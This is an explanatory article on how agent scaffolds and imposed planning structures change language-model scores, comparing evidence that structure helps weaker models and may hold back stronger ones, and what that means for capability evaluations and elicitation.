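# Safety scaffolds that help weaker AI models and what they mean for capability evaluations

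## What a scaffold is and what an agent's score measures

A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. It supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory that lasts between steps, and the control flow that determines what happens next. Many engineers and researchers call it a harness. A language model alone only produces text, but with a scaffold it can search the web, edit files, run programs and keep working on a task for hours.

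AI companies and outside testers judge how dangerous a model could be partly by running it as an agent on difficult tasks, so the scaffold's effect on the agent's performance also affects their judgement. Some scaffolds are also meant to make the agent safer, by making it commit to a plan in advance or by checking its actions before they take effect. Researchers disagree about whether these scaffolds help models perform better, hinder them, or help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

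### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools (a command-line shell, a planning tool, web search), a description of what the agent has permission to do, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

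The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the README itself. In Bolin's example, it writes a request to run a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model might next request a command that writes a diagram into the file, and Codex would run that too and append the result. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, here a note that the diagram is done, instead of another tool request.

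The only text that carries over from one call to the next is what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. The prompt keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. Other scaffolds drop the oldest messages. In both cases, a programmer chose the method before the task began.

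*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaffold as prompts, tools and control logic. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also include memory management, calls to other models, majority voting over several attempts, and steps in which the model criticises its own work. The planning structure is the part that matters most below. It sets when and how the model must plan, act and check.

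### Four kinds of scaffold

The oldest design still in wide use is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expands an agent's set of possible actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation, but it is added to the context and so influences later steps. To answer a question that draws on two Wikipedia articles, the model writes a thought about what to look up, runs a search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer.

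Even this light structure made the model's reasoning less flexible, though it also kept the model tied to its sources. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed answers and found that faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures. It accounted for 16% of failures with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without acting. Invented facts caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's.

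A planner-then-executor scaffold separates planning from execution. In the version from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the model first writes a complete plan without access to tools. It then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. Given the README task, such an agent would have to plan the diagram before seeing the README or any of the code.

In Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner breaks the task into pieces, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews progress and either declares the task finished or sends it back for revision. The scaffold resembles Triframe, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but so loosely that Starace dropped the label "triframe-style". In Triframe, according to METR (2026), an advisor proposes a strategy before every action, several actors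 suggest possible actions in parallel, and several raters compare them. The agent then takes only the top-rated action.

A minimal scaffold, at the other end, gives the model little more than a command line. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs and feature requests from GitHub, has a separate leaderboard for models given only a bash command line and a plain ReAct loop. A minimal scaffold therefore still has a loop, but it leaves the workflow to the model, which may plan at length or not at all.

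Commercial scaffolds fall somewhere in between. METR describes Codex as a simple loop and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a simple loop that can start helper agents. Both have far more elaborate prompts than METR's own scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks. But Codex's planning tool is optional, whereas Starace's planner-then-executor requires the model to write a plan before it can use any tools. These are different interventions, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

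### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Companies run many of these for commercial reasons, and a smaller number inform decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two capability levels, according to The Decoder: "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models need them even during development. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy also tied capability levels to required protections, though the company substantially changed the policy in February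 2026, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Outside testers make similar judgements. When METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it relied in part on the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The figure comes from running the model inside a scaffold.

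For such purposes a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Choosing and tuning a scaffold is a large part of it, along with wording prompts, allowing extra attempts and sometimes training the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation obtained and the best score obtainable from the same model, and it can be wide. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks under light elicitation and 62.2% under heavy elicitation.

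OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That is the right way to read such a score, but it doesn't show how far the model's true capability lies above the bound. Evaluators also put more effort into some models than others. Starace notes that METR, in its main time-horizon study, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and elicited the rest more lightly.

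### What a published score holds fixed

It helps to write an agent's score as a function of four things:

S(model, scaffold, task, budget)

The budget is whatever limits the attempt, such as tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money, time or number of tries. "Task" here includes the environment the agent works in and the marking method, which *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists as separate influences. A leaderboard that reports one number per model uses a single scaffold, set of tasks and budget, and varies only the model, so each number measures the model in combination with those choices.

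ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much this matters. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping moves. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

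OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a larger difference with a newer model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tested GPT-6 Astra in a standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and in a second scaffold with OpenAI's own memory features. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the second, which also cost about a third less to run.

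Across all effort settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Reasoning effort therefore appears to matter a lot in the first scaffold and very little in the second, partly because a score near 100% has little room to rise. The effects of the four arguments of S do not simply add up. Neither scaffold imposed a planning structure, and the whole difference between them came from memory, so a large scaffold effect is not by itself evidence about planning.

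Token budgets need the same scrutiny. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens in each of two scaffolds, then noticed that its results in Claude Code were still improving near the limit. It reran the test with 32 million tokens, and the estimate barely changed, so the limit had little effect in that case. Without the rerun, nobody could have known whether a low score was due to the scaffold or the token limit.

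A model-scaffold interaction occurs when a scaffold's effect on the score depends on which model is inside it. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one made some models more accurate and others less. Such interactions can change the ranking of models.

### Capability ceiling and deployment performance

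An evaluator with a fixed model can want to know either of two things. One is the capability ceiling, the best the model can do on a task under any scaffold within a stated budget:

ceiling(model, task, budget) = the maximum of S(model, scaffold, task, budget) over all scaffolds

The other is deployment performance, which is S with the scaffold set to the one people actually use. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard meant to measure maximum capability should run several scaffolds and take the best result, while one meant to measure typical use should fix the scaffold that users will have. Nobody can try every scaffold, so apart from chance variation, the best result found is only a lower bound on maximum capability.

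Which of the two an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon should measure the best performance the model can reach, because a determined attacker will replace a scaffold that works badly. A hospital choosing an agent to handle its records needs to know how that agent performs as installed.

Many published scores are meant to compare models on equal terms. SWE-bench's command-line leaderboard and ARC Prize's standard scaffold both serve this purpose, and a plain, shared scaffold is a sensible choice for it. ARC Prize now reports its two conditions separately for this reason. It is a mistake to read a score from a shared scaffold as the most a model can do.

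### Safety scaffolds

Developers add a safety scaffold to make an agent's conduct safer or easier to oversee. They add a performance scaffold to get more tasks done, or to get them done more cheaply. Most products mix the two. According to Bolin, Codex's prompt describes a sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run), lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask the user for permission. Those are safety parts, while the planning tool and compaction are performance parts. If OpenAI removed the sandbox, the README task would be no harder, but a bad command could do more damage. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

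Safety scaffolds differ from scaffolds meant to raise performance more in purpose than in mechanism. Starace built the planner-then-executor scaffold to see whether planning ahead would raise scores. It would become a safety scaffold, with little other change, if a person had to approve the plan and the executor could not depart from it. A rater can likewise look for progress or for danger. Yao and colleagues already recommended ReAct partly because people can read the agent's thoughts and edit them midway.

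Because of this overlap, evidence about ordinary planning structures also bears on safety scaffolds. It carries over only in part, because developers will usually drop a performance scaffold that lowers scores but may have good reason to keep a safety scaffold that does, in which case the deployed system's performance includes that loss.

### The hypothesis that structure helps weak models and constrains strong ones

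In *Freehand*, Luo (2026) calls the choices built into a scaffold a "crutch" for weaker models and a "cage" for frontier ones. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) makes the more guarded claim that ready-made tools support models that cannot reliably express what they intend through a bare command line, and can add overhead for models that can. Luo's claim covers prompts, tools, time limits and memory rules together, while the other study's covers only tools. Neither isolates a planning structure.

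For planning structures the hypothesis can be stated with the score function. Hold the task and budget fixed, and let the benefit of structure for a given model be

benefit(model) = S(model, structured scaffold) − S(model, minimal scaffold)

The hypothesis is that this benefit is positive for weak models, shrinks as models get stronger, and at some point turns negative. The benefit could shrink without turning negative. A strong model that already solves nearly every task has little to gain from any scaffold, so its benefit would fall towards zero even if structure never harmed it. Starace pre-registered an even milder prediction, that the choice among scaffolds would matter less for frontier models. Adding structure to an evaluation would lower the strongest models' scores only if the benefit turned negative, and those are the models whose maximum capabilities matter most for safety.

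## How an imposed planning structure changes what a model does

A scaffold can put a plan in the prompt, where the model may ignore it, or enforce the plan through control flow, as a planner-then-executor scaffold does. In both cases, the score changes only if the structure makes the model do something it otherwise wouldn't. Different models also need different corrections. A structure that keeps one model from stopping after five steps may only slow down another that already checks its work twenty times.

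### Keeping a weak model at work

Some weak models stop before trying anything. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tested a coding scaffold with and without planning, keeping the rest of the scaffold the same. When planning was on, the scaffold asked for a plan on the first turn and included the current plan in the prompt on every later turn. The weakest of the four models tested, Nemotron-3 30B, solved 25.2% of tasks with planning and 13.6% without it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked GitHub issues.

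According to the run logs, half of this model's runs without planning ended within 5 turns, and 68.6% ended before it had edited any file. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns, and only 27.8% ended without an edit. The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model going long enough to attempt a repair.

The stronger models did not give up early, and planning shortened their runs. Nemotron-3 550B's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because it spent fewer turns rechecking an edit it had already made. Its costs fell by about 30%. Its success rate fell by 2 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

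A plan can also bring in knowledge that the acting model lacks. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) used Qwen3-Coder-30B for all repairs in Claude Code and varied only which model, if any, wrote the plan. Qwen solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the repair began, so the gap between no plan and any plan includes the value of that exploration. The gap between Qwen's own plan and Sonnet's is better evidence that the content of a plan matters. Plans by Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Sonnet, led to slightly lower scores than Sonnet's (54.2% to 56.0%), perhaps because they required reasoning that a small model can't do.

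Making a model follow a search procedure does not always improve its planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on formal planning puzzles and made them search methodically, with separate files for positions still to explore, positions already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of eight models, this worked no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were better at judging whether a single action is possible and what it would change, but barely better at working out which goals are reachable. Keeping records of the search did not make up for this weakness. All the models were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

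### Catching errors and enforcing a format

SWE-agent, a widely used coding scaffold, has a prompt that advises the model to follow a four-phase plan but doesn't enforce it: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs from four models under eight conditions, including one with no plan. Every model solved fewer issues without the plan and more when the scaffold repeated it every five steps. As a run gets longer, error messages and file contents fill the prompt, and the original instructions appear to lose their influence.

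The validation phase shows how a checking step can help. When Liu and colleagues deleted it from the plan, GPT-5 mini did much worse, because it had been using that phase to find its own bad patches and revise them. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip validation when left to itself, and it lost little. (Starace also looked at how often agents recover from failed actions on GAIA, which comes up later with the evidence on stronger models.)

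A scaffold also has to be able to process the model's output. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Nemotron-3 30B, when given only a bash command line, kept calling tools it had learned in training that were not available. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended with such calls. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files raised the 30B model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points. Nemotron-3 550B did 3.6 points better with bash alone, at about half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command.

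Whether ready-made tools help depends on the task as well as the model's strength. Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 23.2 points higher with them on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in the command line anyway. Richer tools can also make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had agents carry out chains of 20 requests on the same code. GLM-5.3-Flash's rate of regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work, was 26% in a minimal scaffold and between 36% and 62% in three scaffolds with more tools. None of the three completed more chains than the minimal scaffold with any of the four models compared.

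### Adding one part at a time

Most studies compare whole scaffolds, which makes it hard to tell which part affected the results. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds parts one at a time to a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. It uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent can experiment with a finished program and must rebuild it from scratch. Two strong models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 42.88 and 45.14 in the minimal scaffold.

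Two of the parts used subagents, which are separate runs of the model that start with a fresh history, do one job and report back. The task-specific subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. The general subagents covered ordinary stages of software development, such as requirements analysis and architecture design. The tool registry added four tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files. Explicit planning was a to-do list of at most ten items, with a reminder when the model had not updated it for several rounds. Skills were written guides that the model could choose to load.

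| Part added to the minimal scaffold | Score change, Qwen3.7-Max (points) | Score change, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) | Change in prompt tokens (Qwen / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% / −10% |
| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% / +19% |
| Explicit planning | small gain | small gain | +21% / +4% |
| Skills | small gain | somewhat larger gain | +13% / +3% |
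| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% / +52% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% / −77% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% / +7% |

The to-do list, the part closest to a planning structure in the narrow sense, did little for either model. Its small gains could be chance, since Hu and colleagues give one score per configuration. General subagents raised the number of tool calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek, but both scores fell. The subagents that helped had jobs fitted to this test, and whoever designed them had to know what the test required.

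With all the components enabled, the gain was smaller than the combined gains from the two best components. The full version included context compression and general subagents, which had each lowered scores when added alone, and Hu and colleagues did not test the full version without them. Both models were the strongest in their families, so the component results don't show how the same components would affect a weak model. The paper's wider comparison of ten models, covered later, is relevant to that question.

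### Too much exploration and too little

Hu and colleagues read the failed runs and found two opposite mistakes. In excessive probing, the agent runs the original program again and again with small variations, misses the program's main functions, uses up its budget and finishes in a hurry. In insufficient probing, the agent tries the program about twenty times or fewer, assumes it understands the program, writes its own version and checks that version with a few quick tests.

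The full scaffold corrected both excessive and insufficient probing. On jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent in the minimal scaffold probed the original 133 times, and its program passed 24.68% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it probed 43 times, and its program passed 68.17%. On calcurse, a calendar program, the number of probes rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 61.74% to 75.18%. Hu and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, but across Qwen3.7-Max's runs as a whole, fewer had very high or very low probe counts once the model had the task-specific subagents.

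These were failures of a strong model, which weakens the idea that structure only makes up for missing ability. Qwen3.7-Max could evidently have written a much better jq, but it misdirected its effort. Structure can help with that at any level of skill, as long as it directs effort to the right place.

### Committing to a plan too early

A planner without tools has to guess at whatever it cannot see. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured how much this guessing hurts performance. In one test, agents had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms were connected. Some agents assumed which rooms were connected, planned the whole route and replanned when a move failed. Others planned only as far as they had seen.

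The agents that planned the whole route solved about as many problems as the cautious agents but made many more failed attempts. When they received accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious agents, but without the statistics they saved little. They also treated the statistics almost as facts. An agent in a simulator can try again after a wrong move, but some wrong moves on a real computer are hard to undo.

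Replanning after exploring recovers part of the loss. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that web agents completed considerably more of their subgoals after one round of replanning, even though the revised plans were less similar to human-written plans for the same tasks.

Agents can also fail without an imposed plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared planning strategies using the same model and agent design, on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. Agents that picked the best-looking link at each step often made a bad first move and never recovered, and their accuracy fell quickly as the chains grew longer. Looking ahead before choosing helped. The database in that test always contained a correct path, so an agent that looked ahead was examining real links, whereas the planner in the nine-room building was inventing them.

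A plan can also require a step that the model does badly. Each model in Liu and colleagues' study solved between 11 and 34 issues only when it had no plan, or between 4 and 16 after excluding issues whose outcome varied between reruns. The standard plan required the model to write a test reproducing the bug. The model wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues suspect that it may sometimes have remembered the published fix from its training data.

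They also conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Some of the most dramatic evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, but part of its trouble was in how it wrote tool calls. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, the model wrote them as plain text in 349 of 497 tasks, and SWE-agent could not execute them. Adding a harmless instruction to summarise the changes at the end caused the same failure in 413 tasks. These failures seem to reflect the model's sensitivity to the prompt more than the quality of either plan.

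### Losing information between phases

An executor that receives only the finished plan doesn't know which options the planner rejected, or why a step seemed necessary, unless the plan mentions it. It may also abandon the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary ReAct agent a plan and checked whether it carried out the steps in order. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, three models did so in 22% to 27% of runs. Models were least likely to follow long plans. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 66% of its shortest plans and 5% of those with more than ten steps.

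Oota and colleagues then built the plan into the control flow, with a separate executor for each of four planning styles. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Enforcing a plan can evidently work better than suggesting one, but that probably doesn't explain all of the ALFWorld gain. The best style there, "search", carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run, so some of the improvement may come from extra tries. The best style differed between benchmarks and sometimes between models on the same benchmark, and the models were poor at choosing it.

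### Spending a fixed budget

Structure uses tokens and time, which matters when a test limits them. *ShellBench* (2026) ran the same models in several scaffolds on everyday tasks. The choice of scaffold had little effect on the pass rate but a large effect on how much work the models did. Eleven models read 61% more file text in Claude Code than their own average across scaffolds. The average run took in 500,000 tokens in Claude Code and 192,000 in a scaffold called Pi. A cap of 300,000 tokens would cut off the average Claude Code run but not the average Pi run, which could turn a small difference in scores into a large one.

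Hu and colleagues lowered ProgramBench's usual limit of 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 142 steps in the minimal scaffold and 204 with every part added, so the cap may have cut some of the longer runs short and made the full scaffold look slightly worse than it is.

Making a model split up a task can be expensive even when it works. One task in *LongHarness Bench* (2026) was to find the odd ones out in a large packet of memos. One scaffold split the text into pieces, sent them to additional model calls and had the main model combine the answers. It found 92% of the odd memos and cost $7.23. With a minimal scaffold, the model put the facts in a table, checked them with a short program and scored 100% for $0.58.

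### Compressing memory

Context compression was the most harmful part in Hu and colleagues' table, yet *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found it very useful. The size of the context window explains the difference. With a window of 32,000 tokens, scaffolds that managed their memory beat one that did not by an average of 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, because 78.7% of the unmanaged runs overflowed and stopped. With 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 2.7 points. Compression helps runs that would otherwise overflow, but it also discards detail, so it only harms runs that would have fit in the window anyway.

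ProgramBench runs had more unused context and more detail to lose, since the agent must remember many small facts about how the original program behaves. In the minimal scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max's prompts averaged about 38,000 tokens per call, far below the 350,000-token budget that Hu and colleagues set for compression. Much of the damage may therefore have come from another feature of the same component, which moved large tool outputs into files and left only short previews in the prompt. With compression on, the model also stopped after an average of 62 steps, compared with 104 without it.

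*MemoryTax* (2026) claims more broadly that selecting in advance what a memory system keeps is a workaround for weak models and has significant drawbacks, and that strong models do better searching the raw record with their own tools. This claim fits the pattern, but the evidence comes from a single conversation with 152 questions and one run per condition.

### Habits from the scaffold used in training

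A model may also do badly in a planning structure because it learned to work in a different one. Developers often train coding models on records of successful runs, and most open collections of such records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that a model trained this way learns the scaffold's planning conventions. These include any written plan at the start and less visible habits: how small the steps are, when to stop exploring, which tool call follows which, and what to do after a failure.

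They first moved models between scaffolds. In the table, SWE-Lego and Nebius are models that their developers trained on OpenHands runs, and each base model is the version before that training. The figures show the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego (trained from Qwen3-32B) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | Nebius (trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
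| OpenHands | 29.0 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

The trained models' scores vary by more points between scaffolds than the base models' do, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training created this dependence on the scaffold. But the base Qwen3-32B already lost 72% of its best score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, a larger share than the Nebius model lost. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because its tool calls were in a format OpenCode could not read. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds differ in tool formats and memory handling as well as planning, so the table alone cannot isolate the effect of planning.

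Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each with a planning phase followed by a repair phase. One version, trained only on the planning phases, improved from 42.8% to 53.8% in Claude Code with no written plan, so it had learned something about how to work as well as how to write plans. Asking it to write a plan first didn't help further (53.2%). A second version, trained on both phases, had learned from examples of plans being carried out and could make use of them, scoring 55.8% with a plan and 52.8% without one.

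Without a written plan, the second version gained 10 points in Claude Code but only 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, so some of what it learned was general and some was specific to Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues did not train a comparison model on repair phases alone or on runs with bad plans, so some of the gain may come from training on successful runs of any kind.

Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still followed most of the standard four phases, while the two DeepSeek models usually went straight from finding the code to patching it. When the plan told models to run the project's existing tests at the start and end, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests unprompted, hardly changed, but DeepSeek-V3 got worse. So a strong model may do badly in an imposed structure because the structure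 clashes with its training, not because the model is strong.

### A toy model of task length

Structure can repair errors but also cause problems, and the balance depends on how long the task is. In an illustration with invented numbers, a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. The structured scaffold repairs half of the failed steps, which raises the chance of getting through each step to (1 + p)/2. However, its rigidity, for example from a plan made too early, multiplies the final chance of success by 0.85.

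success in a minimal scaffold = pⁿ

success in the structured scaffold = 0.85 × ((1 + p)/2)ⁿ

| Model | Steps | Minimal scaffold | Structured scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (p = 0.80) | 10 | 11% | 30% |
| Strong (p = 0.98) | 10 | 82% | 77% |
| Weak (p = 0.80) | 40 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Strong (p = 0.98) | 40 | 45% | 57% |

At 10 steps, structure helps the weak model and hurts the strong one, as the hypothesis predicts. At 40 steps, the strong model gains 12 points, while the weak one stays near 1% and improves too little to show up clearly in a test of a hundred tasks. Even a model that gets 98% of steps right usually makes a mistake somewhere in 40 steps, which the scaffold may repair. On tasks of 17 steps or more, these repairs help the strong model more than the scaffold's rigidity hurts it. The weak model makes so many mistakes over 40 steps that it almost always fails even when the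 scaffold repairs half of them. Task length alone can therefore reverse which model benefits, so two studies with opposite results may both be right about their own tasks.

The reversal depends on assuming that rigidity loses the scaffold the same share of its successes however long the task is. If the scaffold instead lost 15% of its successes for every 10 steps, it would lower the strong model's success rate from 45% to 35% on the 40-step task and hurt that model at every length. Real scaffolds probably do both kinds of harm. A badly chosen first plan may do about the same harm on tasks of any length, but Oota and colleagues found that agents abandon long plans far more often than short ones, which suggests that the harm from planning in advance grows with length. The calculation also assumes that both models repair the same share of their mistakes. A weak model that has to check its own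 work may well catch fewer than half of its mistakes, in which case it would gain less than 19 points even on the short task.

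## Evidence that structure helps weaker models and holds back stronger ones

Suppose a planning structure raises a weak model's score by 20 points. A strong model using the same structure might gain 5 points, gain nothing or lose 5 points. All three results fit the claim that structure helps weaker models more, and people often cite one as if it were another. But an evaluator who wants to measure the strong model's capability ceiling should keep the structure if it raises the score, can drop it to save money if it makes no difference, and has to drop it if it lowers the score.

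Only a loss would make structure the "cage" that Luo describes. The best evidence for a loss comes from Luo's own scaffold, Freehand.

### How Freehand works

Luo and nine co-authors, from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, released Freehand in December 2026. They apply the "Bitter Lesson" to scaffolds. This is the argument that knowledge built into an AI system by hand helps at first, but general methods eventually outperform it. In a scaffold, every preset is a decision made before the model has seen the task.

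Freehand leaves most of those decisions to the model. Its prompt is about 200 words and prescribes no workflow. The model has a single tool, a bash shell, and sets its own time limits for commands. It also edits its own history, so it can delete the contents of a long file once it has found the line it needs. Codex instead compacts the history automatically. In Freehand, a meter shows the model every turn how much of its resources it has used.

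Freehand removes a great deal at once. It starts a session with about 350 tokens of fixed instructions and one tool, compared with about 15,100 tokens and 23 tools for Codex and about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools for Claude Code (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*). It also has no sandbox by default (alokrm, 2026, *FreeHand Agent Harness*).

### Freehand against the companies' own scaffolds

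Luo and colleagues compared Freehand with three scaffolds, each built by the company that makes the model: Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They tested frontier models from all three companies on tasks from five domains, in 11 pairings of model and benchmark. Freehand scored higher in all 11, by 5.1 points on average, at 49% lower cost. When they reran the scaffolds side by side to measure speed, the other three took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand.

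Eleven wins out of eleven are unlikely to be due to chance. If the scaffolds were equally good and the pairings independent, this would happen about once in 2,000 times. The pairings are not independent, however, because the same three model families recur in them. Freehand's designers also ran the comparison themselves. But the first-party scaffolds had an advantage, because developers tune them to their own models and, as Thangarajah and colleagues found, models can adapt to a scaffold during training. A model's worse performance in its own developer's scaffold is therefore better evidence that the scaffold is holding it back than worse performance in an unfamiliar one.

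Lower-tier models did better in the first-party scaffolds than in Freehand. alokrm, in an AI-assisted summary of the project's documentation and press coverage, reports that these models scored 5 to 7 points lower in Freehand. On those figures, the benefit of a first-party scaffold over Freehand changes from about −5 points for frontier models to between +5 and +7 for weaker ones, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

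It is harder to say what the weaker models lacked. They may have needed a workflow to follow, but Freehand also requires a model to do jobs that most minimal scaffolds don't, such as deciding what to delete from its own memory and how long a command may run. A weak model could lose points by doing those jobs badly even if it planned its work well.

### How much of the gain comes from dropping planning rules

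Freehand's 5.1-point lead could come from any of its changes, not only from dropping workflow instructions. Luo and colleagues found that Freehand also beat a scaffold that offered only bash but still fixed the workflow and the time limits. Extra tools can't explain that win, because neither scaffold had any, but the workflow, the time limits, the memory or the meter could.

A small test in *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) suggests that time limits deserve more attention than they get. Alfred and Bob built two scaffolds. The prescriptive one required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and had four tools, a 20-second limit on commands, a cap on tool output length and automatic compaction. The other copied Freehand's design. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 twice on each of eight tasks in each scaffold, for 64 runs in all.

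The models failed three runs, all in the prescriptive scaffold and on the same task, a software build that takes 35 seconds. That scaffold cut commands off after 20 seconds, and both models spent 8 to 10 turns struggling with the build. When they could choose the time limit, they picked a longer one and finished in three turns. Both models passed every run of the other seven tasks in both scaffolds, though the prescriptive scaffold's required workflow and other presets made its runs slower and more expensive.

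Alfred and Bob chose the slow build because they expected the fixed limit to fail on it, so it is not evidence of how often such limits matter in ordinary work. They also did not reproduce the reversal, since Haiku, like Opus, did better with less structure. The tasks were probably too easy for Haiku to need help.

Memory is another possible explanation. *kw-bench* (2026) compared four scaffolds built around the same basic loop, and ran Codex and Claude Code with a model from a different developer. The scaffolds differed most in how much tool output they put back into the prompt. Claude Code returned 6.78 million characters over the run and Codex 3.75 million, while two independent scaffolds, OpenCode and micro-cc, returned fewer than 300,000 each. Claude Code had turned a PDF into page images and resent every image to the model on each later call.

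When Claude is the model, reading a PDF as images can be an advantage, so the gap in Luo and colleagues' comparison was probably smaller. But a model that can edit its own history can delete the images after reading them, and that alone could account for much of the cost saving.

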